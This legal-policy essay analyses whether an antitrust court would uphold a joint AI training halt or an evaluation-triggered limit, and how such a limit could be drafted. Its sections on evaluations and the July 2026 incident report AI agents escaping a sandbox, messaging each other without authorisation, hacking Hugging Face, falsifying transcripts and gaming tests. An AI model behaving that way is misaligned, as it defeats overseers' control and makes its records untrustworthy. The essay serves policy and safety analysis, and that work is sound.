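| No developer would stop on its own, and the halt stops everything | 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Developers would stop half of the models on their own | 50 | 100 | 80 | 60% |
| As in the row above, but the halt misses 15 models | 50 | 85 | 80 | 86% |
| No developer would stop on its own, and the court looks at what happens after the halt ends | 0 | 50 | 80 | 160% |

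The second row is bad for the plaintiffs. If developers would have caught the easy cases without any agreement, the halt's benefit consists of the harder cases, which the tests miss more often. The plaintiffs' own evidence that developers behave responsibly without an agreement would then weaken their case.

The third row represents the halt more realistically. A ban on training above a set size doesn't cover a dangerous model just below that size, or an existing model that becomes dangerous after fine-tuning (a smaller round of further training). The developers therefore can't compare the plaintiffs' imperfect tests with a perfect halt.

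The last row shows the results after the halt has ended and training has resumed, if six months of research produced safeguards for half of the dangerous models and the other half went ahead without any. Under the alternative, every model that fails the tests must stay on hold until it has safeguards, so the tests do better than the halt even though they miss 20 models.

The Ninth Circuit might accept 86 percent as "virtually as effective", but it probably wouldn't accept 60. The outcome for the 80 percent in the first row is harder to predict, and the developers would argue that the number of models is the wrong measure. If a hiring ban loses 20 percent of its benefit, a laboratory loses some research, but a single missed model might help someone kill thousands of people. If the judge accepts that preventing those deaths is the benefit at stake, she is unlikely to consider a 20 percent failure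 rate minor. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the halt postpones the same danger for six months and doesn't require a safeguard at the end. They would need evidence, such as a research plan that nobody expects to be completed before the halt ends.

### The plaintiffs' case against a halt

The plaintiffs would first argue that a blanket halt stops harmless work. D, for example, has no dangerous model but would still lose six months. A halt can also delay safety work, because developers often make a model safer by training it further. Alaga and Schuett would let a paused developer retrain a model that failed its evaluation to make it safer, but their scheme otherwise forbids training that model further, so the plaintiffs' version would need to state this exception clearly.

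A halt also gives developers less reason to be careful, because a company whose models pass every test must stop for as long as a company whose models fail. Under limits triggered by evaluations, each developer wants its own models and similar models at other companies to pass. Alaga and Schuett think this would encourage developers to invest in safety and share what they learn.

The plaintiffs' strongest evidence may be the developers' own safety policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training and deployment when a model failed evaluations. A developer that trusts tests to decide whether its own work can continue will have trouble convincing a judge that tests are too crude for an agreement. OpenAI's charter contains a different kind of trigger, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building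 artificial general intelligence, typically when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define the rival or say what counts as close. The charter is a poor model for a court order, but it shows that OpenAI once thought it could make stopping depend on an event.

The developers can answer that a company may adopt a policy because it is better than nothing, and that Anthropic could change its policy when circumstances changed, as it did in February. A company also interprets its own policy, whereas rivals bound by a contract would argue over borderline results.

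The plaintiffs could add a survey of 51 experts, cited by Alaga and Schuett, in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The result shows that evaluation triggers had wide support among experts by 2023, but not that triggers work as well as a halt. The question was about what developers should do after finding a danger, and the developers' concern is a danger that nobody finds in time.

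### The developers' case for a halt

The developers would reply that a model can do damage before anyone sells it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a secure "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, even though the company had improved its security after the attack on Hugging Face. A limit on release would not have prevented this. The developers could also cite the repeat escape as evidence that a two-month pause may end before anyone has fixed the problem, because a company can add safeguards, resume work and have the same kind of accident within months.

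The plaintiffs could answer much of this objection by proposing that an auditor test a model earlier, at set points during training and again before employees use it. Frequent tests cost money and slow down work, and the Ninth Circuit rejects alternatives that cost significantly more. But the developers would have trouble objecting to the cost of a few extra tests when they are willing to give up six months of training. They would do better to argue that a model could become dangerous between tests.

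The halt has a clearer advantage in verification. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is running a training job above the agreed size. Under limits triggered by evaluations, they would also have to decide whether a model failed, which other models are similar and whether the new safeguards are good enough. Developers with billions of dollars at stake would dispute each of those decisions. A halt may therefore do more good despite being less precise, if its simplicity leads everyone to comply.

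But a halt is harder to check than this suggests. Felstead expects verification of any pause to pose difficult technical problems. Inspectors would need to watch many data centers at once and make sure that nobody had split a large job into smaller ones. A shared auditor would already have access to the models. A judge would want to hear from engineers how much harder the auditor's inspections would be than checking a halt. The objection fails if they need 40 inspectors instead of 30, but it may defeat the alternative if no inspector can reliably tell which models are similar.

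The developers have their best argument if the benefit they proved is time. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 2.8 times in six months and 1.4 times in two. Without a halt, researchers who need six months to develop a safeguard for today's models would finish it when the latest models are much more capable. The alternative slows three developers for two months, and only after a model fails an evaluation, so it provides no extra time if every model passes.

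The plaintiffs could reasonably cite Alaga and Schuett, who suggest that research during a triggered pause is unusually valuable because researchers can study a real model with a dangerous capability. Two months with such a model might teach them more than six months without one. But the developers could reply that the agents that attacked Hugging Face already gave researchers plenty to study.

The other answer is that some of the time gained may not last. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers could keep improving their methods on smaller models during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ends. If developers recovered half of the lost progress in the first month after a six-month halt, the halt would have provided about three months of lasting delay. They could prevent this by also banning research on better methods, but their agreement would then be even broader and harder to inspect.

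### How the accepted aim changes the result

Most of these arguments matter only for certain aims.

| Benefit the court accepted | What the alternative provides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can help make a biological weapon stay off the market until they have safeguards | A hold on each model that fails, for as long as it lacks safeguards | The plaintiffs probably win |
| Nobody trains or uses such models without safeguards | A stop during training, if a test finds the capability early enough | Close, and dependent on the tests |
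| Researchers get six more months before models become much more capable | Two months at most from one failure, and none if every model passes | The developers probably win |
| Customers can trust the AI products they buy | Test results that customers can compare | The plaintiffs may win with a common testing standard alone |

In the first row, the halt fits its purpose poorly because it ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has built a safeguard. The plaintiffs might win there even with tests that catch only 80 percent. In the third row, they would probably lose even with perfect tests, because those tests still wouldn't slow down a safe but very capable model.

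The developers are therefore best off at this step if the aim they proved was gaining time, but they would also have to show that the halt gains it. Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs several leading developers in more than one country. If a fifth company kept training, the four could each lose six months while the most capable models kept improving. The plaintiffs could then argue that the halt gains little time and that their alternative has to gain only as much.

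### The alternative is an agreement too

If the plaintiffs win, the court strikes down the halt but doesn't approve the alternative, just as the Supreme Court didn't approve the pay limits it left in place in *Alston*. Developers who replaced a halt with a limit triggered by evaluations could face a new lawsuit from other subscribers, who might persuade a different judge to apply the per se rule.

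The developers could argue that an agreement they can't lawfully make is not a real alternative. This argument is weak by the third step, because the judge has already applied the rule of reason to a broader agreement with the same purpose and would have little reason to condemn the narrower one per se. It would be stronger if she had applied the rule of reason only because the halt supported a joint research program that the plaintiffs' version had no connection to.

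A new plaintiff could also propose something narrower than the triggered limit, but under *Alston* courts refuse to make marginal adjustments. Reducing the restriction from 6 developer-months to 5 would be marginal, unlike the reduction from 24 to 6. A common testing standard would be a substantial change because it would reduce the restriction from 6 to zero, but the plaintiff would have to prove that developers act on the test results.

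Congress could remove some of this uncertainty. Felstead proposes amending the 1993 Act to protect pauses that respond to narrowly defined safety triggers, such as a newly discovered capability, and that follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. An evaluation-triggered limit could qualify if the developers wrote it carefully, but a six-month halt that began on an agreed date regardless of test results would not.

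## How reliably evaluations can trigger a limit

In the four-developer example, the tests caught 80 of every 100 dangerous models, but that figure was invented and nobody has measured the real one. A doctor can check a cancer test against the patients who later fall ill, but it would be unacceptable to check a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons by waiting for someone to build one. The experts in a real case would have to argue from indirect evidence, and whether an alternative met the Ninth Circuit's "virtually as effective" requirement would depend on which experts the judge believed.

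### What a test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may differ from what it usually does. ExploitGym, for example, uses 898 tasks to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company runs this test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. If the filters were on, the score would partly reflect their effect and not just the model's ability.

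A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one, since a model may fail a task only because it was tested poorly. Anthropic (2026), in the public record of changes to its safety policy, admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic also found that one group of tests could not establish the safety margin its policy called for, because it could not confidently predict how abilities would grow with scale.

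Even a clear score needs interpreting. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If those tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 78 percent, and a limit triggered at 80 percent would never take effect. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Developers who agreed to use ExploitGym would still have to agree on which tasks to count.

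Developers can test a model during training, before employees use it, before release and after release, but nobody is checking it between tests. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six because rushed testing had produced worse results. At the growth rate METR measured, the length of the tasks a model can complete would almost triple in six months.

### From a score to a decision

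Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy made the decision to pause almost automatic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Alaga and Schuett's scheme.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without such safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger". A plaintiff would propose something close to it for the whole industry.

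Anthropic dropped the trigger on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's usual reason, that less careful rivals would set the pace if Anthropic paused alone. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, a statement the plaintiffs would surely quote. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

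OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, shown here in their 2025 versions, also tie safeguards to capabilities.

| Framework | What calls for a response | What the developer does | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A judgment that a model has passed a threshold | Applies its own planned safeguards and reports publicly on the risk | It aims to meet its stricter industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that rivals are doing so |
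| OpenAI, 2025 | A "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Adds safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An early-warning test suggests that a model is near a critical level | Plans a response and reviews the case for safety before release | Its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

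Each company judges its own results and keeps the option of reacting to its rivals. The developers would cite this as proof that they need an agreement. But Anthropic's conditional promise also helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that at least one developer would accept a common threshold if the others did.

Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is the most damaging sentence for the plaintiffs, because if Anthropic can't write the trigger in advance, a plaintiff will struggle to. The plaintiff could reply that Anthropic was writing about every catastrophic risk at once, while her limit concerns one capability. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and hopes that outside bodies will eventually judge such arguments. The plaintiff could also let an auditor judge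 the developer's argument, but that would give the auditor the kind of discretion that weakens Felstead's case for the rule of reason.

### Why experts disagree about thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard these lines are to apply. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year. At double speed, they would make it 81 times as effective, because two ninefold gains would fit into one year.

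An evaluator can't tell from a test score how much AI has sped up progress in the field. She has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, then decide how much of the difference AI caused. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. In April, Anthropic rewrote the definition because readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar.

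Outside experts have not settled the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. It reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Four rival developers with money at stake are unlikely to find such evidence easier to interpret. A plaintiff would do better to choose a threshold for biological weapons, where testers can at least compare people with and without access to the model.

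### Models that recognize a test

A test is less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

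Recognition matters only if it changes the model's behavior, which that experiment did not measure. OpenAI has better evidence that test conditions affect behavior. After the July incident, it measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from ChatGPT instead of its ordinary research setup. A tester can therefore get very different results from the same model by changing its instructions and software, though the finding doesn't show that the model recognized anything. An agreement would have to specify the setup as well as the test.

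Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. Either problem could lead testers to pass a dangerous model. Testers could also make the opposite error, because a model that cheats can score higher than its abilities warrant. A limit based on that score would stop developers unnecessarily.

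### The July 2026 incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking the ExploitGym test and trying to get a passing score. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The most detailed outside account comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records even though it had taken part. They also found that agents had falsified small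 parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that a test's record is accurate.

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging unauthorized messages, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop |
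| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and blocked the test |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

A limit that applied only at release would not have prevented any of this, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. A limit that begins when a model fails a test might also have begun too late, since the break-in happened during the test. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines, so an auditor who meets the developer the next morning can't respond in time.

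The plaintiffs would need an earlier trigger, such as any access to a system the developer had placed off limits. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped in May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The developers would add that their incident responders did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. That argument is fair for a first incident but would be weaker if it happened again.

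The incident doesn't clearly favor a blanket halt either. A halt limits training, and these agents were running models that OpenAI had already trained. But earlier versions of the behavior appeared in training runs in May, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it. A halt that began in April might have prevented the attack if it covered those runs, but one that began in July would not have.

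More testing also creates some danger. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another. A plaintiff whose alternative requires frequent tests would have to show that developers can run them safely. She couldn't dismiss the incident as unique to OpenAI, because Amodei writes that similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

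Drafters can easily leave out events that happen during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack, would require developers to report certain serious events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that it covers only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A plaintiff who borrowed that wording would exclude the incident that the developers are most likely to cite.

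### When tests made developers act

The plaintiffs have their own evidence, and some of the best is from 2025. In an Anthropic trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the company's threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards in May. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability without definitive proof that it did. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for similar risks.

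These cases suggest that developers can deal with unreliable tests by acting before they are sure. But a cautious trigger goes off more often. If a stricter threshold produced three failures in a row instead of one in the four-developer example, A, B and C would stop for the whole six months. That would total 18 developer-months, compared with 24 under the halt, and the alternative might no longer be substantially less restrictive. The plaintiffs' expert has to find a threshold that misses few dangerous models without stopping nearly everyone. The 2025 examples don't help much in finding one, because the developers added safeguards and carried on.

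In other cases, developers did stop. OpenAI shut down the research model in July, but only after the damage had occurred. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The plaintiffs could cite this pause as proof that a release limit is practical, but not that it would prevent accidents during testing.

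OpenAI's review is more useful to the plaintiffs. In preliminary experiments, the company ran one of its product safeguards, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on records from the incident. The safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This kind of monitoring could trigger a limit before an evaluation produces a final score. However, OpenAI tested its own safeguard against an attack it already understood, and an expert would want to see how the safeguard handles a new one.

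### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer could spot problems between formal tests. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch models take shape in training and talk directly to employees. Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that METR had begun work with access like an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and talking to Hugging Face. METR sent six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

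This is close to the shared auditor that a triggered limit needs, and it makes the plaintiffs' proposal look much more practical than it did in 2023. But Anthropic has described evaluators who check and report, and has not announced that they could stop a training run. It also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to pay them. A court might question the independence of an auditor with a billion-dollar partnership. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the July incident, but an unpaid group cannot easily cover every developer all year.

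Confidentiality is another difficulty. In November, METR was able to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. In a triggered scheme, a rival might have to stop work because of evidence it isn't allowed to see. Rivals have good antitrust reasons not to exchange such details, so the scheme would depend on whether they trusted the auditor.

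What investigators can access also matters. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR did not have all of this access in July. A plaintiff could include these rights in her less restrictive alternative, and the developers could hardly call them unreasonable if they had already granted most of them to METR.

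### What each side's expert would have to establish

The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so missing data hurts them more. Their expert could try to measure how often the tests miss a dangerous capability by giving an auditor a mixture of models with and without one, and not revealing which are which. If the auditor correctly identified 18 of 20 dangerous models, the estimated detection rate would be 90 percent, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Twenty comparable frontier models with a known dangerous capability don't exist, so the expert would probably use smaller ones, and the developers would deny that the results apply to frontier models.

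| Disputed fact | What the plaintiffs' expert needs to show | What the developers' expert would try to show |
|---|---|---|
| Missed capabilities | Tests find nearly all models with the specified capability | Models have passed good tests and later proved dangerous |
| Behavior under test | Results hold when the setup resembles real use | Small changes in the setup change the result |
| Harm before a result | Monitoring can stop a test or training run in time | Serious damage can happen within hours |
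| The threshold | Independent evaluators usually reach the same decision | Competent evaluators disagree about the same evidence |
| The halt | It would miss many of the same dangers | It would prevent dangers that tests miss |

The developers' expert can't win on the last point by listing cases where tests failed, because a halt would have failed in some of them too. She would need to identify dangers that arise only in training runs above the agreed size and that no evaluator could catch in time. The training records from May might help her if the runs they cover were large enough.

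The developers hold most of the records that could settle these questions, including internal test results, ignored alerts and estimates of how often a safeguard fails. The plaintiffs could ask the court to order disclosure of these records and of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A judge could let the plaintiffs' experts read that evidence under a confidentiality order.

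## Drafting a limit that can be defended as narrow

Lawyers who draft a limit on AI training can prepare for the third step by leaving out any restriction a plaintiff could easily show is unnecessary. This won't protect the agreement if the court applies the per se rule or refuses to count safety as a benefit. But a narrow agreement looks less like a cartel, which may also help the developers at the earlier stages.

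Suppose four developers begin with this clause:

> To promote the safe development of AI, the parties will not train any model above the agreed size until all of them are satisfied that it is safe to resume. Each party will keep the others informed of its development plans.

### From the aim to the record

The aim comes first because every other term has to fit it. "The safe development of AI" could justify almost any restraint, so a plaintiff would call it a pretext. A better draft would name one danger, such as a model giving people substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developers would then need a new agreement to deal with other dangers, including agents that attack other companies' computers.

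A ban on all training above a set size also stops harmless work. The draft could instead cover only a model that has failed a test, and stop its further training, internal use and release, with an exception for training that makes it safer. Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires defining which other models are similar. The drafters could avoid this by obliging other companies, after one company's failure, to test their own models of equal or greater training size within 30 days and stop only those that fail. Felstead is troubled that under the shared-auditor version a developer can lose output because of a rival's result, which this rule would prevent. However, a dangerous model might stay in use for a month before anyone tested it.

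A measurable trigger prevents the parties from calling a pause whenever one would suit them. A contract could set the limit at the point where people using the model score twice as high as people with only the internet, a ratio somewhat below the result of Anthropic's 2025 trial. It would also have to specify the tasks and the number of participants, because in a group of ten, one or two experts could decide the result. But a developer can train a model to score just below any fixed limit, and a model with a ratio of 1.9 may be nearly as dangerous as one with a ratio of 2.1.

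An outside auditor should apply the trigger, so that a market leader can't use a doubtful result to hold back its rivals. A numerical trigger leaves the auditor little discretion, which helps Felstead's argument for the rule of reason. But the auditor would then have to ignore warning signs that the drafters did not foresee, like the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged before they attacked Hugging Face. Each developer could still stop in response to those signs, as long as it decided alone.

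If a stop has no end date, a slow auditor could make the limit as restrictive as a six-month halt. If no stop can last more than 60 days, a failure at three developers causes at most 3 × 2 = 6 developer-months of delay. Three such failures in a year would cause 18, so the draft also needs an annual maximum. Ninety days per developer would keep the total for three developers to 9 developer-months. Capping the stops is probably the drafting choice that reduces safety most, because the joint limit could end while the danger remains. Each developer would then have to decide alone whether to continue, under the same commercial pressure that made them want an agreement.

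The first draft lets nobody resume until everyone is satisfied, which gives each company a veto over its competitors' output. The contract could instead let a developer resume once its safeguards block, say, 98 of 100 attempts by the auditor's experts to get the dangerous help. It could also let the developer resume if the auditor hasn't answered within 14 days. That protects the developer from delay, but an overworked auditor might then let a dangerous model through by default.

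The agreement should also leave each developer free to do everything else, including training other models, selling existing products and setting stricter rules for itself. Otherwise a court could object to its reach, as Judge Easterbrook did with the McDonald's hiring ban. The drawback is that developers may leap ahead when the stop ends, as Alaga and Schuett warned. Letting developers leave the agreement would make it even less restrictive, but a company could leave just before its own model failed. Requiring 60 days' notice would make this harder.

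The draft should omit the promise to share development plans. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) argued in comments to the federal antitrust agencies that sharing forward-looking plans about prices, output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". Instead, the auditor could report only which test a model failed and when. Rivals would still learn from this that a competitor's next product may be late, so the auditor should tell the public at the same time. With less detail about what went wrong, other developers might miss the same fault in their own models.

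Before signing, each developer should record which narrower arrangements it considered, what evidence it had and why it rejected them. A dated record is the best protection against being judged in hindsight. The battery makers could have used one to show that a short hiring ban looked risky when they chose the long one. But the plaintiffs would probably get to read it. If an executive wrote that testing before release would be enough but would let a competitor catch up, the plaintiffs would show that page to the jury. If the company's lawyers wrote the record, they might be able to keep it confidential, but then the company generally couldn't use it as evidence. Comparing alternatives also takes time that developers may not have after finding a dangerous model.

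### The clause rewritten

With those choices made, the clause might read:

> The parties want to prevent people from getting substantial help from their models in making a biological weapon. If the auditor finds that a model at least doubles participants' scores on the test in Schedule A, its developer will stop training, using and releasing that model, except to make it safer. The auditor will publish the result, and within 30 days the other parties will submit every model of equal or greater training size to the same test. A developer may resume when its safeguards pass the test in Schedule B, when the auditor has taken more than 14 days to assess them, or after 60 days, whichever comes first. No party is required to stop for more than 90 days in a year. Each party remains free to do all other work and to adopt stricter rules on its own. This agreement expires after one year.

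The new clause would give a plaintiff less to attack. Cutting the maximum from 60 days to 50 would be the kind of marginal adjustment that courts should refuse under *Alston*. The plaintiff could still propose a common testing standard as a less restrictive alternative. The clause also wouldn't suit developers who want more time for research.

### Asking the Justice Department first

Developers can ask the Justice Department about an agreement before they carry it out. Felstead explains that under the business review procedure, the Department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favorable letter does not grant immunity, because the Department can change its mind. According to its rules, however, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it cleared after full disclosure. This matters to executives because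 violating section 1 can be a felony.

Two letters from the COVID-19 pandemic show how limited an acceptable proposal can be. In April 2020 the Department said it would not challenge five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that were working with federal agencies to get protective equipment and medicines to hospitals. In July it gave a similar answer to six companies, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, that were developing antibody treatments. Since nobody knew yet which treatments would work, the companies wanted to share information about factories, capacity and raw materials so that they could expand production quickly once regulators approved one. They promised not to exchange prices or production costs, and their cooperation was to last only as long as the pandemic required.

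AI developers could limit their agreement to a single subject, ban the sharing of prices and tie the agreement's end to an emergency, as the drug companies did. The purpose would be harder to match, because the drug companies wanted to make more medicine sooner, while the developers would be asking permission to produce less. The Department would be much more likely to approve joint testing than a joint pause.

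Another problem is that ordinary reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. During the pandemic, though, the agencies aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days of getting the necessary information. Felstead suggested in 2025 that developers had not asked for a review because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain. The Department also publishes requests and its replies, so a plaintiff could read the developers' own description of the agreement.

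### The Cooperative Research Act and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would probably cover joint safety tests but not a pause. It applies even in private and state lawsuits. Participants can limit their liability to actual damages by notifying the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, but only for conduct within the scope of the notice.

The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information that members contributed or of the venture's results. This exception would probably cover a promise by testers not to use what they learn about a rival's unreleased model. It would not cover a promise to stop training, because the purpose of that promise is to slow the work down, not to protect secrets.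 Separate exclusions cover agreements that restrict what members sell or what they produce outside the venture, so a limit on releases would also be excluded.

An excluded agreement loses the Act's protection and is subject to ordinary antitrust law, but it isn't automatically illegal. Developers might therefore want to put joint testing in a contract of its own, where the Act clearly covers it. But that would make it harder to argue that the limit is ancillary to the testing. The Act also protects only people who make or perform a contract, and Just Security points out that formal contracts often don't suit urgent safety work.

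A standards body is another option. Since 2004 the Act has also covered organizations that develop voluntary standards through an open process with balanced interests, a right of appeal and consensus. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought such a body could deal with AI safety under existing law, and Felstead raises the possibility that a shared auditor might act as one. However, the 2004 amendment protects the organization and not the participating companies. If the four developers used the body to agree that they would all stop training, it would not reduce their antitrust exposure. The body could more safely publish a test and a recommended threshold, and leave each developer to decide how to respond. Reaching consensus among many interests also takes time, and may produce a weaker test than the most careful developer wants.

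The Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as a subject for further study, could protect the companies themselves. Section 708 of the Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense to federal and state antitrust claims. Before such an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find in writing that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved by an agreement with less anticompetitive effects. The developers' record of alternatives would be useful for that finding. But they can't use section 708 without the government, and the administration dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging".

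| Route | What it offers | Could it cover a joint stop? | Does it affect private and state lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A statement of the Department's present intentions | Yes, if the Department agrees | No |
| Cooperative Research Act | Rule of reason and, after notice, actual damages only | Probably not | Yes |
| Standards body | The same protection, for the body itself | Not for the developers | Yes, for the body |
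| Defense Production Act | A defense for participants | Possibly, if the government sponsors it | Yes |
| Agency guidelines | An explanation of how the agencies judge agreements | Possibly, if new ones address it | No |

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the federal *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. Under their test, an agreement could be reasonably necessary to achieve a collaboration's benefits without being essential, but not if the parties could achieve similar benefits by "practical, significantly less restrictive means". The agencies considered only alternatives that were realistic for the business. The test covered alternatives that became available after the companies signed as well as those available at signing, so a company that relied on it would have needed to keep its record of alternatives up to date.

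The guidelines also had "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. One covered companies with no more than 20 percent of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. The leading AI developers would probably have too large a combined market share for the first zone and, if they all joined, would leave too few rivals for the second. Neither zone applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

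The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists among their reasons that the guidelines did not reflect later case law, relied on outdated policy statements and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes. Ferguson, then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the commission and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into a replacement. They did not indicate whether or when they would issue one, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that they extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21.

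Several commenters asked the agencies to address AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wrote specifically to request guidance on safety and security collaboration. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about safety testing and standards, and a16z proposed a safe harbor for evaluating AI models. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wanted rule-of-reason treatment for safety standards open to everyone. These requests concern testing, standards and information, so granting all of them would still not make a joint training pause legally safe.

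The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

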